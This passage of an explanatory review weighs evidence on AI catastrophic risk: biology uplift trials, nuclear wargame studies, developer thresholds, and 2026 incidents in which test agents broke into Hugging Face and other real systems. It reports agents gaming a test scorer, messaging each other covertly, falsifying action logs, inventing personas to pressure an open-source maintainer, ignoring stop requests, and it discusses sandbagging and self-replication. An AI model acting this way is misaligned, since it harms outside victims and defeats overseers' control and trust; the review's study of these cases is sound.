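Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit is about 86%. A modest benefit is therefore the best guess, but no benefit remains possible and a tripling looks unlikely. The team chose this analysis after the main result proved uninformative, so it deserves less weight than one registered in advance. Multiplying 1.4 by itself for each task, which would give nearly a threefold benefit over three tasks, would be a mistake because the tasks are not independent of each other. The model's estimate for the whole core sequence is only about 1.3.

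The AI seems to have helped with parts of the work. About 69% of the AI group kept cells alive and growing, against 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The team tracked 22 intermediate steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of them. The AI group did worst at choosing the right pieces of DNA, because the models often recommended the wrong ones and beginners couldn't tell. People who used the AI more did no better than those who used it less. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, which fits the idea that much laboratory skill is tacit and easier to show than to describe.

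However, more than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard for beginners because it relies on hands-on skill. At least some tacit knowledge seems easier to acquire than the history of weapons programmes suggests, if the learner has eight weeks, a good laboratory and plenty of videos.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain anything, and could do each step separately without joining them into one project. But they could not study at home and had only four hours of training in how to use AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Sentinel Bio funded the trial. Each had a seat on the advisory board, but neither had authority over the design.

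The trial's greatest limitation is that it used older models. Participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only partway through. Developers have released several generations since, and no comparable trial of the 2026 models has appeared.

### Examinations and written plans

Models do much better on written tests. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) contains 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Virologists with internet access correctly answered about 22% of the questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. The beginners in Cambridge had access to o3 among other models, and nearly all of them still failed to finish.

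Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Beginners with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But the models alone often did better than the beginners who used them.

These findings conflict with the laboratory trial less than they appear to, because the examinations measure only whether the model knows the answer. Experts wrote the examination questions in precise technical language. A beginner has to work out what the problem is, describe it, notice if the answer is wrong, and then carry out the work by hand. The trial measured all of these steps together.

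This is mildly reassuring about human misuse, since a person who doesn't know what to ask gets less out of the model, but it is less reassuring about a misaligned AI, which would not need a beginner's questions. If the AI did the planning itself, its own exam results would be more relevant than the laboratory trial, which would mainly show how much trouble the AI might have with unskilled helpers.

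Some experiments ask people to write plans, a test that falls between exam questions and laboratory work. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without a version of Claude that had no safeguards. By July 2025, Anthropic was the only one of seven developers to have reported such a trial. In a later test, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to plan for a catastrophic biological scenario. They averaged 64% of the available points with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, and 37% with the internet alone. Even the best plans had flaws, so the graders judged none of them fully viable.

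That is a substantial improvement for people who already know a great deal. The method's weakness is that graders have to judge whether a plan would work without anyone trying it. Past weapons programmes failed over problems their planners had not foreseen, and a grader may miss the same problems.

Skilled people with a laboratory may gain more from AI than beginners do. In December 2025 OpenAI reported a harmless experiment in which GPT-5 suggested changes to a routine laboratory procedure and scientists at the start-up Red Queen Bio tested them. After several rounds the procedure was 79 times as efficient. There was no comparison group of scientists working without AI, so the figure does not measure uplift. Nobody seems to have run a controlled laboratory trial with experienced biologists, although they would need much less help than beginners to do something dangerous.

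The latest models do not outperform experts on every task. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, scored about 44% on finding mistakes in laboratory instructions, below the experts' 54%. But ability is spreading beyond the companies that keep their models on their own servers, and one model's refusals protect people only if the alternatives also refuse or are much less capable. The biodefence newsletter *Five Things* (2026) describes a RAND study in which Anthropic's models refused most of the tasks, while several open-weight models, which anyone can download, did surprisingly well. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from China, was the most successful at these tasks.

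### Viruses that an AI designed

Some AI systems learn from genetic code in roughly the way a chatbot learns from text, and can write new sequences. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (September 2025), King, Driscoll and colleagues used two such systems, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. Doctors hope to use bacteriophages against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

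The researchers had the AI generate many variations on a well-studied bacteriophage. They filtered these with other software, then had about 300 made and tested them on bacteria. Sixteen produced working viruses, and some of those outgrew the natural one.

This result was important because it showed that an AI could write the whole genome of a working virus, in which all the parts have to function together. But it is still far from creating a virus that could cause a human pandemic. The bacteriophage has only about 5,400 letters of genetic code, compared with about 30,000 for the virus that causes Covid-19. The researchers started from a natural template, knew exactly what they were looking for and could test each design quickly in a dish. About 95% of the designs they tested did not work.

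The developers of the Evo systems also left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. This reduces the danger from these systems, but anyone who builds another could include those viruses.

The hardest step in designing a pandemic may be predicting how the disease would spread among people, because experiments in a dish can't show this. A superintelligence would still be guessing until the disease was spreading, and the bacteriophage experiment suggests that even good guesses need a lot of testing.

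Biological design software has so far required specialists to run it. The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, considers what changes when AI agents run it instead. An agent can plan a task, remember earlier results, choose among several tools and carry out a long series of steps. If agents become good at this, a person with a chatbot could get results that used to require a computational biologist. A misaligned AI could also benefit, since a general model that is mediocre at writing genomes could use a specialised tool that is good at it.

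### Chemistry

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known experiment on chemical weapons, which took place entirely on a computer. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, searched for new medicines with AI software that normally avoided molecules likely to be poisonous. For a Swiss conference on the misuse of science, the researchers had the software look for poisonous molecules instead. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 that it predicted would be highly toxic.

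The team made none of the 40,000 molecules. Some were known nerve agents that had not been in the training data, so the predictions evidently had some value. But most were only predictions, and nobody knows how many of those are as toxic as the software calculated, how many would stay stable for more than a moment, or how many a chemist could make.

The study alarmed people because it had been so easy to do. The researchers wrote that they had worked in drug discovery for years without giving misuse much thought. The study is less alarming as evidence about weapons, because attackers have always had enough known poisons to choose from. Aum Shinrikyo used a substance that chemists had known since the 1930s, and a list of new molecules would not have solved the problems it had in making and spreading that substance.

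Later research has concentrated on the laboratory work that comes after the list. In *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (2023), Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues connected GPT-4 to robotic laboratory equipment. Their system, Coscientist, looked up how to carry out well-known, harmless reactions, wrote instructions for the machines and corrected its own mistakes. People moved the plates from one machine to another but made no decisions. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a much larger project, in which GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 experiments for an automated laboratory and reduced the cost of making a protein by 40%. People still prepared and loaded the materials.

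These systems weaken the argument that an AI can't do physical work, because it can run experiments through a laboratory. But the staff of these laboratories knew what the experiments were for. An AI that wanted to make a weapon in one would have to hide its purpose from the staff or find staff who didn't care.

Chemistry has no equivalent of the Cambridge trial, so there is less evidence on uplift in chemistry than in biology. This gap matters less for the largest catastrophes, because chemical weapons are unlikely to cause them.

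### What the developers conclude

Developers have to choose precautions without waiting for better trials. Several have set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards.

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons. The second, CB-2, concerns new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The main reason is that it differed only modestly from the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. According to Anthropic, these weaknesses limit its ability to replace scarce human expertise.

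In June 2026 Anthropic described this judgement as much less clear for Mythos 5 than for previous models, and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, from 1 September, also acknowledges some uncertainty.

OpenAI has a similar pair of levels, "High" and "Critical". A model is High in biology and chemistry if it could give a beginner meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI first applied this level to ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and to GPT-5 a month later. It called both decisions precautions and said it had no definitive evidence that either model could provide such help. The Cambridge trial took place during the same weeks and did not find a large effect. That result is consistent with OpenAI's decisions, because a company that waits for proof will apply its safeguards too late. "High"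 and "CB-1" are therefore evidence of what developers are unwilling to rule out, but only weak evidence of what a beginner could do.

OpenAI's Critical level comes closest to the scenario of a misaligned AI. A model can reach it by helping an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or by completing the whole process of making a biological threat without human involvement. Most other thresholds measure how much a model helps people, but a model that is bad at instructing people could in principle still do the work itself.

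Companies also write and revise their own thresholds. CB-2 used to cover models that could assist teams with moderate resources and expert support, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* from ConductAtlas, which records changes to company policies. It now covers models that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and the new version is more specific. It also looks harder to reach, since a model could greatly help a team of experts long before it could replace the best of them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the updated threshold among the changes to its policy. A 2026 finding that a model has not reached the threshold may therefore use a different definition from a 2025 finding.

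### How far outsiders have checked

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two external evaluators that tested the model before its release, Frontier Design and METR. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined whether Opus 5.5 would greatly speed up AI research. Its evaluation did not cover weapons, so it is not independent support for the judgement on them. METR had access for ten working days, used five tasks, and did not set out to verify whether the model had crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

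For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risk. Its own assessment relied heavily on a small number of specialists, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. With only three, a different choice of specialists might have led to a different answer. Outside reviewers of the published evidence agree that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but they relied on Anthropic's account of the tests and did not run any themselves.

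OpenAI had an outside organisation, SecureBio, test ChatGPT agent before release. SecureBio keeps some of its test questions private and checks whether a model does much better on the rest, which would suggest that it had seen them during training. It also gives developers only overall scores, so that they can't train a model to pass particular tasks. These are sensible precautions against inflated scores, but they don't protect against a model that performs badly on purpose.

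Secrecy makes these results harder to check than most scientific findings. A laboratory that publishes a detailed test of weapons knowledge may help people who would misuse it, so outsiders have to rely on summaries. Other dangerous industries usually solve this problem with an inspector who sees everything and publishes only conclusions. AI companies mostly still choose their own inspectors and decide what to show them.

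### Simulated nuclear crises

Nuclear weapons already exist, so an experiment can test what a model does when it has them, without needing to measure whether it could make one.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), an early experiment by Rivera and colleagues, had eight copies of the same model each run an imaginary country for two simulated weeks, choosing from actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The experiment covered five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All five tended to escalate, often in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most violent actions came from a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to be a helpful assistant.

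Those models are long out of date. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate game with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played the leader of one of two nuclear superpowers in a crisis. There were 21 games, six for each pair of models and one for each model against itself. The games used seven crisis scenarios, which variously concerned an alliance, resources, the fear of a first strike or the survival of a government.

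Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention, and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither saw the other's choice until both had chosen. To imitate accidents, the game had a small chance of replacing a model's choice with a more violent one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

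At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Went as far as threatening a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself, so each appearance accounts for about seven percentage points. In the last column, GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, but both times it had chosen a less extreme action that the accident rule then escalated. Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once.

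No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing badly. The opponent backed down after only about 25% of nuclear threats and attacks.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently depending on whether the game had a deadline. Without one, it was cautious, used nuclear weapons in only one of six appearances and lost every game against the other models. When the game had a fixed last turn, it used them every time and won 75% of its games. Payne suggests that training had made it reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. The deadlines came with particular crises, so other features of those scenarios may partly explain the difference. Still, testing GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have given a badly mistaken idea of how it played when there was one.

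### Does a game predict conduct?

There are good reasons to doubt that a model would do the same with real weapons. Payne himself calls the scenarios deliberately artificial. The states are fictional, and the games have winners, whereas a real leader can survive a crisis without winning it. Some instructions also pushed the models towards aggression, so a model that played aggressively may have been following its assigned role. One side's leader had a reputation for taking risks, and at least one scenario included a warning that the opportunity might not come again.

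The same applies to deception. Payne describes it as spontaneous, and no instruction told the models to lie. But the rules had them announce an intended action and choose their actual one in secret, which invites bluffing, as in poker. Claude kept its word when the stakes were low but often went further than it had announced when they were high. The games show that these models can bluff skilfully, but not that they would deceive the people they work for.

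No humans played Payne's game, so the 95% can only be compared with real crises, in which no leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Humans are sometimes less careful in games. In *The Second Nuclear Age*, the political scientist Paul Bracken recounts that Proud Prophet, a secret American war game of 1983, ended in all-out nuclear war. By his account, the result frightened the officials who took part into dropping some of their more reckless ideas. An experiment that Payne cites did compare models with national security experts, in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive, and small changes in how the researchers described the crisis made a large difference.

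If wording matters that much, changing it may also be an easy way to reduce escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), by Elbaum and Panter, reused the design of an earlier wargame with two simple changes that needed no technical skill, and escalation fell substantially. This is useful for an army that wants an adviser less likely to escalate, but it is less reassuring about the models' underlying tendencies, because a tendency that one user can suppress so easily might be brought out by another user or an unusual situation.

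One argument for taking the games more seriously is that human players know nobody will die, whereas a language model has no obvious way to distinguish a game from a real crisis. A model advising a government would also receive a description of the situation and a list of options, and the same system that played the game would produce the answer. Models do sometimes detect that they are being tested, but it would be rash to rely on them to detect that a crisis is real.

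So the games give some evidence about what could happen if a government gave today's models a role in its nuclear decisions, which is one of the three nuclear routes the RAND team considered. They give very little evidence about whether an AI would want a nuclear war for its own purposes, because the rules gave the models their aims, and the danger from a misaligned AI would come from the aims it already had.

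### Promises to keep humans in control

No government is known to have given a language model authority over nuclear weapons, and several have promised not to. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping humans in control of every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over that decision, the first time the American and Chinese leaders had said so together.

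The Lima statement is shorter and narrower than the 2022 one. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information on which that decision rests, so a president could order a strike after an AI misread the radar and still comply. The statement also has no means of verification, and one would be hard to devise because neither country will let the other inspect the software in its command posts. Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal, was not a party to it.

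Later commitments have added a little. The American defence act for 2025 made it national policy that AI should not compromise the safeguards on nuclear weapons, including the requirement for human action in carrying out the president's decisions. In late 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. The resolution is not binding, and the United States and Russia voted against it, evidently because they prefer to keep setting their own policies.

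These promises help protect against the danger that Payne's games illustrate, that a government in a hurry will hand the decision to an AI. They offer much less protection against an AI that deceives the humans in control.

### From today's models to a superintelligence

Success in these experiments is better evidence about a superintelligence than failure is. If current models can outscore virologists and design a working bacteriophage, a far more capable system presumably could too. But a better model might get a beginner through a laboratory procedure even where a model from 2025 failed. The interval in the Cambridge trial, with its upper end at 2.62, applies only to the models of that summer and the people who used them, so it sets no limit for later systems.

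The part of a failure that comes from the physical world is more likely to persist as models improve than the part that comes from the model. King and colleagues had to make about 300 viruses to find 16 that worked. A better designer might have needed to make only 30, or three, but would still have had to make some to know whether they worked. The number a better designer would need is one of the most important unknowns in the dispute, and no experiment so far has come close to measuring it.

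The beginners in the trial also decided when to ask the AI for help and what to ask, and many never showed it a picture of their work. A superintelligence with human helpers could instead direct the work, watching through a camera, noticing mistakes as they happened and telling the helpers what to do next. Hong and colleagues think that tools that demonstrate a technique, for instance through augmented reality, might make AI more useful to beginners. The trial therefore probably underestimates what an AI could achieve with unskilled helpers, though providing the laboratory had already removed one large difficulty.

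A misaligned AI might do worse on a test than it could, if a poor score meant weaker safeguards. Tests of human misuse do not have this problem, because the evaluator tries to get the best out of the model, as a person who wanted its help would. A finding that a model has not reached CB-2 is therefore reliable only if the model was trying. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its August risk assessment that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Both limitations are much more serious for a superintelligence than for Opus 5.5.

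For this reason, a series of results would be more useful than any single one. If researchers repeated the Cambridge trial with each new generation of models, a steadily rising success rate would show how fast the models' advice was making up for participants' lack of skill. A sudden drop would raise the question of whether the model was deliberately underperforming. The trial took eight weeks and 153 people, which is expensive for academic biology but very cheap for the companies whose models it tested.

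## What AI agents connected to the internet have done

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents they were testing had acted against real people or companies. The agents were working on cybersecurity problems unrelated to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. But their conduct is relevant to two of the five conditions, a harmful aim and access to the outside world. Until then, most of the evidence on both had come from arguments and games. Much of what investigators know comes from the agents' chains of thought, the running notes a model writes as it works through a task. Here, "believed" and "wanted" are shorthand for what an agent wrote in those notes and what it did next.

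### The break-in at Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, in July. They did so from inside a test that was supposed to keep them off the internet. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. They then gained full control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. Most of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and they ran with weaker safeguards than its public products.

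Hugging Face reported an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed something wrong on 19 July, eight days after the attack began, and linked it to the intrusion a day later.

OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents that should have been working alone found a way to leave each other messages. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that took them often passed parts of them on to others.

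Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a test's automatic scorer worked. The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 hacking problems. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and some problems were impossible because the test's makers had included software flaws that nobody can exploit. The 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the problems the agents discussed with each other. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any problem without solving it. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had found the answer and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier and passed.

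Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, had a similar impression. He told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious while it worked out what it could do.

Karnofsky's argument that very many copies of an ordinary AI could defeat humanity depends on the copies cooperating, and the incident gives some evidence for and against this. Several agents ended their own runs, at the risk of failing their tasks, to gather information for the rest. Others got in each other's way and ignored requests to stop. Some refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. One agent held back because it thought an action was unauthorised, then went ahead when another copy told it to and gave it six minutes.

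The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. More than 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained small falsifications, all of them tests that were easy to spot. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents were trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine the later attack on OpenAI's own network, so the only source for that part is OpenAI's own account.

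### Three companies that nobody meant to attack

The news from OpenAI led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into the real systems of one of three outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that ran the tests had left them connected to the internet.

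Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic doesn't say how many of those runs actually had open internet access, so the rate among runs that did could be higher.

The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs, recognised each time that the system was real, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. Early on, it had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the calendar showed 2026. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped without prompting once it concluded that the target was real.

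Anthropic sees a possible sign that newer models respond better, but rightly adds that three incidents are too few to be confident. The models' confusion about whether they were acting on the real world may matter more than their release order. Payne's nuclear games raised the question of whether a model could tell a game from a real crisis. Mythos 5 had strong evidence that it was acting on the real world, but explained it away.

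The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the attacks, even though the intruder made no particular effort to hide. An AI would not need superhuman skill to stay hidden from organisations like these.

### Deceiving a stranger

Of the three incidents, the one at AISI, a government body that tests advanced models, is closest to the part of the scenario in which an AI works through people. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise involving seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

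In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into publicly used open-source software. It invented several people and used them to press the volunteer in charge to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The volunteer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says several cases came close and that preventing harm depended on somebody being careful.

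Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) went wrong, compared with one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates overstate how often a fresh agent would misbehave, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them.

The Institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to see what the models could do, so the agents had not broken out of anything. It had also set up some exercises badly, which led agents to conclude wrongly that they could succeed only by going beyond the task. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the bad setup is only part of the explanation.

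### What the agents were after

The published reports on these incidents describe no agent that sought a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, lasting control over people, or a way to run without human upkeep. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and none of its models tried to copy itself elsewhere. The Institute's agents were trying to finish their exercise. The attack on Hugging Face subsided after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, because the agents existed only while OpenAI's computers ran them.

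The agents showed instrumental convergence on a small scale. OpenAI reports that some of them stopped working on their own problems and began collecting access and login details that might be useful to the group. Thorstad had objected that an agent need not pursue power merely because power would help it. These agents did pursue it, at least in the form of access to other people's computers. But they wanted it for a test score, and the test was due to end within days. Such a small aim gives an agent no reason to disempower anybody, so the incidents do not resolve Thorstad's main doubt.

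Training seems to have strengthened the tendency. OpenAI found that, during a training run that contributed to the main model, agents tried to probe forbidden parts of the system increasingly often and sent each other more unauthorised messages. Developers can change what training rewards, which is encouraging, but a company could also strengthen such a tendency for months without noticing.

A record of what agents did in July can't show how much further they would have gone. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to examine whether an agent would have been willing to do something more severe in other circumstances. Nobody has yet answered that question in the Hugging Face case.

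### Early warning or faulty test?

Many specialists blame the people who ran the tests. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says in Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that security was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the attack a case of negligence. Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

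Good evidence supports this reading. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT models, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's automatic monitors did not cover the July test. The company says that if they had, they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Staff missed chances too. One OpenAI team had seen an agent using a shared message board in late May, but the staff who dealt with a related breakdown in July did not know what it meant.

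OpenAI nevertheless calls the incident a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, writes in Planned Obsolescence that she personally considers it one too, and that it might be the last.

With this remark, Misra concedes much of their argument. If training produced agents that broke into another company to get a better score, then those agents were misaligned, even though nobody programmed them to rebel.

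A faulty set-up is probably the better explanation of what happened, but that offers little reassurance about the future. Three careful organisations that specialise in this danger made serious mistakes with their tests within about four months. Other organisations will make mistakes too, and the models they test will be more capable. The best new safeguard is reading the agents' chains of thought, which works only as long as people can understand them and the agents write down what they are actually doing.

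### Staying switched on

An agent that runs on its developer's computers stops when the developer switches it off. To avoid this, it would have to copy itself to machines elsewhere and keep the copy running. RepliBench, a set of tests AISI published in April 2025, separately tests the skills this would take: getting money and computing power, copying a model's weights, starting the copy on a new machine and keeping it running. The best model at that time could do many of the tasks, but struggled with identity checks and with setting up a copy that would last.

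By December 2025, two models had success rates above 60% on the Institute's self-replication tests. The Institute warned that the models would still be unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, and it had not seen a model try to replicate of its own accord. Success rates on individual steps also overstate the chance of completing the whole process. If replication took four independent steps and each worked 60% of the time, all four would work only about 13% of the time. These results predate Mythos 5, so today's models may well do better.

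The Anthropic incidents include an accidental test of one of these skills. Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an account, and it tried several ways of getting the money for one. All of them failed, but it kept trying until it opened an account without the money. This is a reason not to trust any single barrier too much.

John Thickstun of Cornell University considers it completely unrealistic that a leading model could keep reappearing around the world, because such models need massive data centres and few places could host one. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks an AI could rent computers from a company that didn't know its customer was an AI. Large computing companies host models for paying customers, so a shortage of suitable machines would not rule out such a rental. However, the AI would first need its own weights, a convincing identity and a steady income.

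Even an AI that fully succeeded in escaping from its developer and running on rented machines would depend on people to repair those machines and supply them with electricity. It would therefore fall short of what RAND's researchers thought it would need to wipe out humanity.

### Could agents take over the internet?

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow down. According to NDTV's *AI Swarm Could Take Over Internet In 6 To 12 Months*, Amodei fears that, six months to a year after his essay, a group of AI agents could seize "the entire internet" with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, explains that the warning concerns a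 more capable version of the group of agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Security specialists mostly objected to the word "entire". In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify calls the task nearly impossible because the internet consists of many separate networks built on different technologies. Misra makes the same point in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, saying that this diversity is a defence and that the internet has no central switch.

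One objection is that AI agents cost more to run than an ordinary botnet, which costs its owner almost nothing because the hijacked machines do simple work. AI agents need a large model. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin that attackers must either use a company's model, which the company can monitor and cut off, or pay for the computing themselves. He calls this a leash that no botnet has had before. But it worked poorly in July, when OpenAI was supplying the computing and took more than a week to notice.

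Some of the same specialists think smaller disasters are quite plausible. Moshe Vardi of Rice University told CBS News that it "doesn't have to be the whole internet to be a disaster". Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel says that swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage by compromising a few widely used software suppliers. In 2024, with no attacker involved, a single faulty update from a security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world.

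Amodei described what a swarm could do but gave few details of how it would happen. He guessed the dates from one incident. On the most cautious reading of the dispute, a swarm could plausibly cause serious disruption but not take total control, at least on that timetable.

Even total control of the internet would not remove the physical obstacles to getting or launching a weapon, though it would let an AI falsify a great deal of information. An AI that used this control to bring down the power grid would also cut power to its own computers.

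People may be quick to wrongly suspect a superintelligence. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority in November 2026 led the homeland security secretary to pass on a contact's suspicion that "SI" was to blame. The causes appear to have been a shortage of network capacity, a software bug and the installation of a router.

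### People who ask for biological help

Developers also see some alarming requests from their customers. These are cases of human misuse, so they provide almost no evidence about what an AI would want. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes biological misuse as one of seven kinds of harm.

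In May, a scientist asked Claude to help write a grant application for experiments on a mosquito-borne virus. Anthropic blocked the request, saying the work would have made the virus more dangerous. Lee (2026), in *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*, mentions another case involving bird flu. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the scientists had got round Anthropic's ban on users from certain regions and disguised the purpose of their research. Anthropic closed the accounts but did not name the people, their institutions or their countries, partly because it was unsure what they intended.

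A headline about weapons can obscure that uncertainty. The threat report, quoted in Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, says the same information could help develop a weapon or a vaccine. Terrorists do not usually apply for research grants, but a state programme might well use them as cover. A scientist doing legitimate work in a country where Claude is unavailable would also apply for grants, and would have an obvious reason to hide where the request came from.

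Nobody outside Anthropic can check these cases, and because the company sells the model, it has some interest in showing that its safeguards work. If its account is right, the people asking were already trained scientists, so the results of the Cambridge trial with beginners may not apply to them. Closing their accounts may not stop them, because they could switch to freely available models, as Anthropic has seen hackers do after its safeguards blocked them.

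## Forecasts and expert surveys, and why they disagree

The main forecasts cover events such as a disaster that AI causes by any means, or an epidemic that people cause with or without AI. None of them gives a probability that a misaligned superintelligence will use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The estimates range from one in a million to more than one in five, and much of that range comes from differences in the event, the deadline and who made the estimates.

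### Catastrophe by 2030

Some of the highest recent figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey of 272 experts. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. Over three rounds between September and November 2025, they estimated how much harm each risk would do by September 2030. If governments and companies carried on as before, the experts put the chance of catastrophe, on average, at 21.5% from AI's dangerous capabilities and 21% from AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, affordable precautions, both figures fell to 12%.

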